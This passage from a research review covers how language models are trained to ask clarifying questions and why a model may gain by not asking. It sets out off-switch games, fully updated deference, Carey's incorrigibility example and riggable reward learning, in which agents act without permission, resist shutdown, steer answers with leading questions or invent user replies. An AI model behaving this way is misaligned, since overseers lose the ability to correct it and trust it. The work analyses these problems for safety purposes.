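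Suppose 60% of the people who send a certain request mean one thing and 40% mean another. The assistant can answer the first meaning or ask which one they intended. Raters who meant the first thing prefer the answer, and the others prefer the question. The answer wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it higher, even though a question followed by the right answer would have satisfied everyone.

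HH-RLHF, a widely used set of real preference data, shows this kind of bias. Movva and colleagues found that replies giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions won 7 percentage points more often, after controlling for length. Replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected won 14 points less often. These are correlations, so the raters may have disliked something else about the replies, such as pointless questions.

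Seven points sounds minor, but training can magnify it. If direct advice beats a question in 53.5% of comparisons, a standard reward model scores it higher by

$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{0.535}{0.465}\approx 0.14$$

Training maximises this score minus a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. The best policy multiplies the original odds of giving advice by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.05$ the factor is a little over 16, so a model that used to ask half the time would ask about 6% of the time. A reward model that scored good questions above bad ones would do less damage.

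In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (November 2026), Khebour and Krishnaswamy measured what an ordinary assistant does by default. In their test, a shopper refers to an item in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the model has a list of possible items. The model gains 1 point for naming the right item and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. It can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 points for each. By the same calculation as for the archive, if one question would identify the item, the model should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure.

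Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with no training for this task, asked a question in 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the episodes that needed one. It found the right item 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the researchers told it to answer immediately (79.2%). The 51.9% overstates how often the model asked for unneeded clarification, because the scoring counted any reply that ended in a question mark. Most of these replies offered to add something to the shopper's cart or to help with something else, and only a handful asked which item the shopper meant.

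### Imitating good questions

The simplest way to train a model to ask is to give it examples to imitate. Each example pairs a request with the right response, either a question or an answer. Someone has to label which requests call for a question, and those labels may not match what is ambiguous to the model. For example, "Who won the national championship?" is ambiguous to a model that knows about both tennis and golf championships, but not to one that knows about only one championship.

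Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, therefore let the model find its own ambiguous questions. They began with questions it had handled wrongly and had it rewrite each question $x$ as a more specific version $\hat x$. They then calculated

$$\text{gain}=\bar H(x)-\bar H(\hat x)$$

where $\bar H$ is the model's average uncertainty about each word of the question. If the gain passed a threshold, they treated the question as ambiguous and trained the model to respond with a request for clarification. They mixed in an equal number of questions it already handled correctly, so that it wouldn't forget how to answer.

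Mistral 7B, trained on 1,382 examples chosen this way, scored 83.5 out of 100 for handling trivia questions that GPT-4o had made ambiguous. Training on all 10,036 human-labelled examples gave 76.4. But any request for clarification counted as correct, and a version that picked a stock request at random did slightly better than one that wrote a request about the particular ambiguity. The scores are therefore evidence that the model learned when to ask, but not that its questions were useful. The method also can't teach a model to ask about an interpretation it hasn't learned, because the model will treat that question as clear.

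Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a more reliable source of examples, a program that was given the right item and worked out a short series of questions that would identify it. The model learned to imitate this program. The training set contained 29,635 episodes, including 18,600 that the researchers generated by changing the candidate lists of real ones. After training, the model asked in every ambiguous episode and in none of the clear ones, and found the right item 99% of the time.

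The model needed only about 150 examples to learn whether to ask, probably because it could tell from the number of items listed, which was one in a clear episode and several in an ambiguous one. It needed far more examples to learn what to ask and when to stop. In episodes that needed at least two questions, accuracy was 33% after 150 examples, 71% after about 11,000 real examples, and 88% with generated examples added.

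Imitation can fail completely when nothing in the request marks it as ambiguous. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, fine-tuned models on about 1,300 conversations containing clarifications before applying reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning alone, the models never asked for clarification when answering questions about financial tables. Imitation also counts a needless question the same as a wrong answer, because both depart from the example, so the model won't ask less if questions become more burdensome.

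### Scoring a question by the conversation it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, dealt with the rating problem directly. They used search questions for which people had recorded several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. The assistant proposes a clarifying question, user $i$ replies, and the assistant gives that user a final answer $\hat y_i$. The question's score is the share of the $k$ users who get the answer $y_i$ they wanted:

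$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]$$

A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and a tie goes to the direct answer. Suppose three of five users want one answer and two want another. A direct answer scores at most 0.6, but a question can score 1 if the replies let the assistant give every user the answer they wanted. If the assistant would still answer most users wrongly after hearing their replies, the question scores less than 0.6 and loses. The pairs therefore also teach the assistant not to ask when it couldn't use the reply.

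The table shows results for ambiguous and clear questions combined, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordinary reward model learned from more than 3.8 million ratings of single replies.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.4 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Imitates clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then trained with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
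| Then trained on how conversations turned out | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The new pairs clearly produced better questions, but the models in the last three rows asked every time. When Zhang and colleagues let a Llama 2 model choose, it answered 44% of the questions directly. In 53.7% of cases, its choice agreed with people's labels of whether the question was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for random choices that answered directly at the same rate. It was somewhat better at choosing to answer directly when that answer would have been right.

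Asking also raised scores on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 to 42.9 for Llama 3. Working through a clarification may help a model recall a fact. But the simulated users knew the answer they wanted and may have hinted at it, even though the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated user

In reinforcement learning, the assistant holds whole conversations with a *user simulator*, usually a language model that plays the person answering questions. The simulator has access to the person's intent, and the assistant earns a reward for the outcome. In GRPO, a common method, the assistant attempts the same request several times, and training makes everything it wrote in the better-than-average attempts more likely. If one of those attempts included a useful question and a pointless one, both get the same credit.

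Khebour and Krishnaswamy continued training their imitation model in this way, with a program playing the shopper. They also tried ArCHer, which adds a second network to estimate the value of each turn, and their own method, BACE. BACE leaves the imitation model unchanged and has it draft both a question and an answer at each turn. A smaller trained component, the chooser, then picks one. The last two columns show how often each method found the right item after exactly as many questions as the episode needed.

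| Method | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the model worse at longer exchanges, mostly because it answered too early. In one of the five GRPO runs, it largely stopped asking second questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because reinforcement learning used only the real episodes, about 2% of which needed three or more questions. The imitation model had also learned from 7,243 generated episodes that needed three.

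BACE avoided the decline, but more than 99% of its chooser's decisions followed a very simple rule, "ask while more than one candidate is left". A programmer could have written that rule by hand, because BACE gives the chooser a running list of the remaining candidates. A model that has to generate the candidates itself would not have this list. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that it needs only the outcome of each episode, whereas imitation needs a program that can already work out the best move.

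### Giving each question its own credit

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, gives separate credit for each question. It keeps a frozen copy of the model and measures how much the user's reply raises that copy's probability of the right answer $y^*$:

$$\text{IG}_t=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid \text{with the reply})-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid \text{without it})$$

Suppose a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. "Which period are you asking about?" gets a useful reply. If that reply raises the probability of the right figure from 10% to 60%, the question's credit is the log of that ratio, $\ln 6\approx1.8$, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3. "Could you provide more context?" may only get the user to repeat the request, so it receives almost no credit. Li and colleagues call this credit *counterfactual information gain*, but it measures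 progress towards the right answer, so a reply that revealed something irrelevant about the user would add none, however much uncertainty it removed.

A model that never asks can't learn from this credit, because there is no reply to score. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear request. The reward also includes a score from 0 to 1 for the final answer. Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,952 questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o playing the user.

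| Version of CIGAsk, Qwen2.5-7B | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without credit for useful replies | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without rewards for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The rewards for when to ask account for most of the asking. Without them, failed questions were also about twice as common. In a typical failure, the model wrote a question and then made up the user's reply. The credit for replies improves the answers that follow. When the model in training scored the questions instead of the frozen copy, it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.607. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

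The complete version asked about 87% of ambiguous requests, but only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, it would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its questions would be needless. A Gemma model with the same training asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the problem isn't inherent in the method.

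The same training may leave a model asking too little on other kinds of questions. On NQ Open, a collection of search questions it hadn't trained on, the Qwen model asked 9.4% of the time, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it doesn't over-ask. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of those questions ambiguous. The annotators may have labeled too many questions ambiguous, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model misses many ambiguities unlike those it trained on.

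What the assistant learns also depends on which model simulates the user. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the results barely changed. With a 3-billion-parameter simulator, the assistant asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight conversations by hand, and the smaller simulator's reply matched its assigned intent in only one. For example, when the assistant asked which period the user meant, the simulator answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although the intent was the change from the first quarter to the second. Good questions therefore earned little credit, and the assistant learned to ask less.

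### Training under limited patience

A real overseer may stop answering at any point, so the order of the questions could matter. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied this with requests for pictures. They had a language model split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, then hid 1 to 15 details from each description and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what it asks. The assistant then writes its own description, and its reward is the share of hidden details it includes.

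They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with a patient user, who answered one question per hidden detail, and another with an impatient user. If the limit was $B$ questions, the chance that the impatient user would answer no more than $b$ of them was

$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With a limit of ten, this user stops after five or fewer questions about 35% of the time.

With patient users, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, the patient-trained model 78.2% and the impatient-trained model 76.4%. When the models couldn't ask anything, all three recovered less than 20%, so training had mostly improved the models' questions rather than their guesses. But training with impatient users gave no clear advantage even when the test users were impatient too. With those users, the patient-trained model recovered 69.1% and the impatient-trained model 65.9%. One possible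 reason is that every detail counted equally in the reward, so training gave little reward for learning which to ask about first.

When the trained models could decide when to stop, they also asked fewer questions than there were hidden details, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per detail. In training they had kept asking until they reached the limit or the user gave up, so they never practised stopping. Their questions also grew 22 to 37 words longer. The reward depended on how much each question recovered, not on how long it took to read.

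Pranav M R and colleagues then had 76 people use the untrained and the patient-trained models. Participants wrote a request for a picture they could see and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534, but they read and wrote more text in total. The trained model's questions improved the final picture's similarity to the target about twice as much as the untrained model's did (0.0160 compared with 0.0085, on a scale where identical pictures score 1). The study didn't measure how tiring participants found the task.

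The improvement suggests that a habit learned from a simulator can carry over to people. But the simulated user's patience ran out on a fixed schedule, while the participants stopped sooner with the better questioner. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulators should too. The participants also had the target picture in front of them, so the study doesn't show how the model would do with someone who is still working out what they want.

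### Learning a goal without asking in words

An assistant can also find out what someone wants by watching them. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant to play an assistance game in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the house plan, but both can place or break blocks. Each correct action adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to list with a probability for each, so a neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each position.

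PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, worked badly here. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. Their method separates the two. The network predicts the goal and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves. It estimates the reward of a pair of actions, one by each player, by averaging over the possible goals $\theta$:

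$$\hat R(h,a)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h)$$

Here $a$ is the pair of actions, $s$ is the current state and $h$ is everything that has happened so far. If the assistant is 70% sure that a position needs stone, placing stone there is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$. If it is 40% sure, the value is $-0.2$, so instead of asking a question, it does better to work elsewhere until the person's own building reveals more.

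The training needed a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions and compared eight models. Models based on the assumption that people build almost perfectly were poor at predicting real actions and produced the worst assistants. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted people well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with search. Working alone, it completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

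With this simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with different assistants. They rated this one 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The correction worked like the answer to a concept query, since the assistant applied it to the whole wall.

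Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train language models in the same way. Messages would be the actions, and a written task description would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the conversation had completed the task. The researchers expect an assistant trained like this to ask clarifying questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. The picture experiment has much of this structure, and its results support that expectation, though they show that the assistant may not learn when to stop.

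### What developers write about intent

Developers also describe in writing how models should handle uncertain intentions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't address a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

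A model that uses context can avoid asking an overseer a question they have already answered. But if it relies on a false memory, like the supposed preference for author-narrated audiobooks, it will not ask.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For a model deciding whether to ask, the difficult cases are those in which the context favours one reading without settling it. If developers train only on obvious examples, the model has to work out for itself how sure it should be before it acts.

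### Planting ambiguities on purpose

Almost all of this training concerns unclear requests, where the user leaves out a fact about that one request, such as the year or which jacket they mean. With a proxy concept, the request may be clear, as in "tell me whether there's a tank in this photograph", but the ambiguity comes from training data that didn't separate tanks from sunny days. A model that has learned to ask "which year?" hasn't necessarily learned to ask which of those two concepts its overseer means.

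Similar methods could train a model to ask about concepts if developers created the ambiguities themselves. The picture experiment suggests that a developer could start with complete information, hide a known part of it and reward the model for recovering it. For concept queries, the hidden part would be the examples that distinguish the possible concepts. A developer could take the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds and give the model only those with matching backgrounds. A coin toss would decide whether "bird" or "background" is the intended concept. The model could question a simulated overseer who knows the result, and then the model would sort new photographs, including some with mismatched backgrounds. Its reward would be its accuracy minus a penalty for each question.

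If half the new photographs are mismatched, a model that guesses the concept gets all the matched ones right and, on average, half the mismatched ones, for an accuracy of 75%. A correct answer from the overseer raises this by 25 percentage points, to 100%. If only 2% are mismatched, asking raises accuracy by just one point, and a five-point penalty for asking would outweigh the gain. The developer could vary the share of mismatched photographs and show the model a sample of the new ones to teach it to ask only about differences that matter.

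Some of the training sets should include a few mismatched photographs with labels. The labels then show which concept is intended, so a model that asks anyway is penalized without learning anything new. The coin toss is also necessary because if the intended concept were always "bird", the model could learn to assume that people care about animals and never ask.

The easiest version would put the labelled examples in a language model's prompt, which would require little change to the reinforcement-learning methods above. Training is harder when the model has learned the ambiguity in its weights. A developer could fine-tune many copies of a model, each on a different ambiguous dataset, much as Shenoy and colleagues trained several hundred copies with known behaviours. The developer could then train a single adapter, shared by all the copies, so that each copy names its competing concepts and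 asks about them, with a reward only for accurate descriptions.

A model trained this way might learn to spot signs of a planted ambiguity instead of the ambiguity itself. One of the CoinRun policies that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask for help similarly learned to ask near ledges because coins were often there. To check for this problem, developers could train a simple classifier to tell planted datasets from natural ones. Khebour and Krishnaswamy ran this kind of check on their generated episodes and real ones that needed the same number of questions, and the classifier did only a little better than chance. Developers could also keep whole kinds of ambiguity out of training, such as those involving backgrounds, and test whether the model still asks about them. However, they can only plant ambiguities they have thought of, and may miss ones that occur naturally, such as the chest drain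 that led an X-ray classifier to miss untreated patients.

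## When the model gains by not asking or by steering the answer

A model that can ask a good question may still stand to gain by not asking it, or by getting one answer rather than another. Most of the work on these problems is mathematical and concerns idealised agents that always choose the option with the highest expected reward.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. As in other assistance games, the robot and the person share one reward, and only the person knows what the plan is worth. Waiting amounts to asking "Is this what you meant?" and accepting the answer.

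Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1$$

A person who always judges correctly would stop only the bad plan, so waiting for that person is worth 7. If the person errs 20% of the time, waiting is worth

$$0.7\times0.8\times10-0.3\times0.2\times20=4.4$$

and the robot should still wait.

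Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good. Acting is worth 9.7, and waiting for the same fallible person is worth 7.88. The robot does better by acting without permission, as it would at any confidence above 88.9%. This calculation uses only the robot's own probability, so it gives the same result when the confidence is misplaced. If the real chance that the plan is good is still 0.7, the robot gets an average of 1 by acting, when it would have got 4.4 by waiting.

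In the earlier value-of-information calculation, a free question could never do harm because the model could ignore the answer, but here it must obey a "no". A robot that is 99% sure its plan is good should still be 96% sure after this person says "no", so by its own estimate, obeying loses about 8.8 in expected value. This gives it a reason not to ask, whereas if it could overrule the person, the question would be useless to it.

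Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For fallible people, they assume that the robot's belief about the plan's value $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is then

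$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the plan's value. As the robot becomes certain, this term shrinks to zero and leaves only the loss from being overruled by mistake.

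A model is sometimes right to bypass a person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because a robot that is too uncertain can't choose a useful plan to propose.

### When the person knows less than the model

The proof assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

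| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average value is 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational.

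If the assistant could include in its question which code it had, the person would approve only the matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. In some games, being able to communicate only part of it makes the best assistant defer less. A model that asks "Shall I go ahead?" without telling the overseer what it knows may get answers so poor that it does better without them.

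The proof also assumes a single round and no penalty for asking. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a robot with 100 rounds to play. When the person tells it to shut down, it learns only that its last proposal was bad, so it stays on and proposes something else. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" restores obedience, because "shut down" then means that no other proposal is worth making. If asking carries a penalty, the robot's best policy is sometimes to act without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that these failures are fairly mild, since the robot typically pauses and is unlikely to carry out the rejected plan.

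### When learning ends in the wrong place

The robot waits because the person knows something it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have objected that this reason can disappear, a problem they call *fully updated deference*. A capable model could study people's behaviour and earlier answers until it had nothing more to learn by asking. It would then pursue its best remaining guess and have no further use for correction. If it foresaw this, it might resist being switched off even now, because it would expect to serve its goal better once it had finished learning.

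This does little harm if the model ends up with the right goal, but it may end up with the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about colours, but no answer would lead it to reconsider the paperclips. The tank learner that asked only about brightness thresholds had the same problem.

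*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example (CIRL is an older name for assistance games). The person's preference is a hidden number $\theta$, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot calculates $2+52\theta$ for the risky action. The faulty robot is properly uncertain about $\theta$, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. These cases contribute $-2.5$ to the person's average outcome, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative.

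Adding an off button doesn't help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty robot assigns shutdown a lower value than carrying on. Checking the robot's predictions may not reveal the fault either. Carey describes a robot that represents a better action and a worse one as a single action. Its predictions of the person's choices appear perfectly accurate, but it performs the worse action every time.

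### Broad priors and fixed rules

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem lies in the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with. If the robot gives the person's true goal some probability and updates correctly, learning should lead it towards that goal, and a robot that has finished learning would have good grounds for its confidence. On this view, developers should keep the prior broad. I think this reply correctly identifies the source of the problem but doesn't remove it. Carey objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, which is far too much to compute, and that any shortcuts would have to be free of mistakes.

 

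*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves open whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring to people.

The other reply is to require the model to defer however sure it is. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, the person could then order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeyed, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes a correctly programmed robot switch itself off too.

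*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent several separate rewards in a strict order. The agent compares actions by the safety rewards first and uses the task reward only to choose among the actions that remain, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer.

An assistant that handles files might have a rule never to delete anything permanently without asking. In the off-switch example, a rule that makes the 99%-sure robot wait loses 1.82 when its confidence is justified and gains 3.4 when the real chance is 0.7, so the rule is worthwhile only if the robot misjudges more than a third of such cases. If a bad plan lost 1,000 and the robot were 99.9% sure, one misjudged case in 200 would be enough to justify the rule. This favours fixed rules for rare, irreversible actions and ordinary calculation for the rest. Even with a fixed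 rule, the model has to recognise permanent deletions, and it may have learned that concept wrongly too.

A model might also defer because it was trained to, without calculating whether it gains by deferring. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems usually have settled goals and lack the uncertainty that the off-switch result requires. It acknowledges the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make a system stably willing to accept correction by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown.

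### What the 2026 work on corrigible assistance proves

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a person who can't communicate a goal to a robot that expects a different one. Two blocks are stacked, and the person and the robot will each add another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

The person wants A and places a block at the side. Many robots interpret actions as if the person were working alone. Such a robot calculates that someone who wanted A would certainly make this move, and someone who wanted B would make it half the time. If it gave A a probability of $b$ beforehand, it now gives A

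$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.2$ this is only one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes B. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side and still completed B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the person cannot get A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would place the block on top, since that move fits B better than A. So when the person places a block at the side, the robot infers A and adds another beside it.

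Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning produces the best possible joint strategy in the limit as both players become perfectly rational. The proof requires that every goal has a signalling move no other goal shares, that signalling doesn't make the task go any worse, and that both players know the robot's starting probabilities. Their paper uses "corrigible" to mean that the person can convey any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at first. The theorem doesn't establish that the robot would accept shutdown, and it doesn't cover cases where the intended goal isn't on the list, so it doesn't answer Carey's objection. If a person who wanted B put the first block at the side without thinking about what that would signal, the robot could also misread their goal.

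### Choosing whom, when and how to ask

A model that does ask may still gain by influencing the answer. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem of an agent that selects the values it will come to have. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem and gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward for success is 10 for a banker and 1 for a doctor. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who wants the highest final reward asks the mother.

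In their notation, a history $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and a learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h,\rho)$. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, from any point onwards. Here $\xi$ stands for the agent's beliefs about its environment. The child's process is riggable, because asking the mother gives the banker's reward function and asking the father gives the doctor's.

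A process is *uninfluenceable* if it meets a stricter condition:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Each $\mu$ is a possible environment, and $\eta$ gives the probability that each reward function is the right one in that environment. The agent's actions can then reveal the right reward function but can't determine it. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree. If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable, because banking is equally likely to be the answer whichever parent the child asks. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent still determines the answer whenever the parents disagree.

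An agent can gain by manipulating its learning process even when that process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is easy.

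They also trained simple agents on the career example in a grid of 12 squares, where each step reduced the score by 0.1, and counted the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asked neither. It remained officially undecided and went straight for the money. Its expected score was 4.9 by its own scoring and −0.1 by the correct scoring. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went to ask the mother even though it could already predict her answer, because its reward would change only when it heard her say it.

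Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward by what the person would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. In the grid, this meant whatever the mother would say if asked, so the agent had nothing to gain by avoiding her or by asking the father. The agent cannot rig a reward defined this way, but somebody has to settle the definition in advance. Overseers usually want to be able to modify the process while it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues say that such a process will almost certainly be riggable.

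A model can also rig the process through how it words a question. Suppose the archive assistant scores 10 for deleting the files when told to and 4 for moving them, which takes longer. A neutral question gets the answer "delete" 80% of the time, and a leading one gets it 95% of the time. If the developers' scoring treats any reply as the overseer's true intention, the neutral question scores 8.8 on average and the leading one 9.7, so training would favour leading questions. Now suppose the scoring uses what the overseer really meant, and wrongly deleting files loses 100 points. After a leading question, "delete" is too unreliable to act on, and the question is worth only 0.2. In most of the training experiments above, the assistant couldn't change the simulated users' intents, which removes this incentive. Training on ratings from real users may leave it in place, because a question can change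 what the person says they wanted.

### Knowing the answer without asking

The agent that avoided both parents could predict their answer but had no motive to ask. Christiano, the commenter on Arbital's page about ambiguous inductions, thought the hard part was motivation rather than induction. Christiano suggested building systems that respect people's preferences about how the systems compute, including when they ask for clarification. Turner (2022) similarly argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it.

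The reply was that a system may still be learning what a "user" is. The next comment on Arbital agreed, adding that easier inferences can guide harder ones but that designers must think hard about how confident the system is at the lowest level. That level matters even for a language model that already knows a lot about people, because if the model counts anyone who replies as its overseer, it can choose whom to ask, as the child did.

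Some of these problems have appeared in trained models. Armstrong and colleagues' agents learned to avoid questions and to ask pointless ones, though in a tiny world built to reward this. Matsnev found that language models overstate their confidence, and the off-switch robot stops waiting when it does the same. Some of the models that Li, Wu and Meng trained asked a question and then invented the user's reply, but they may only have failed to stop writing at the right place. The arguments about shutdown and fully updated deference are theoretical.

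A model's motive is harder to establish than its behaviour. A model that rarely asks may not have noticed the ambiguity, and narrative bias can mislead an overseer even when the model gains nothing from it. To test for a motive, researchers would have to keep the ambiguity the same and change only which answer benefits the model.

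## Testing whether a model asks well

A developer who has trained a model to ask needs to test whether it asks when it should, not just how often it asks. The share of unclear requests on which the model asks is a poor guide, because a model that asks about everything scores 100%. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that, in a test that mixed vague and complete instructions, methods with similar scores on this measure could differ substantially in how often they correctly judged whether to ask.

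### What each measure misses

*Precision* is the share of a model's questions that were necessary. *Recall* is the share of the gaps in its information that it asked about. F1, which Matsnev also used, combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. A tester can also compare the number of successes with the number of questions, judge only the quality of the final decisions, or calculate *regret*, here meaning how far the result falls short of the best possible with full information.

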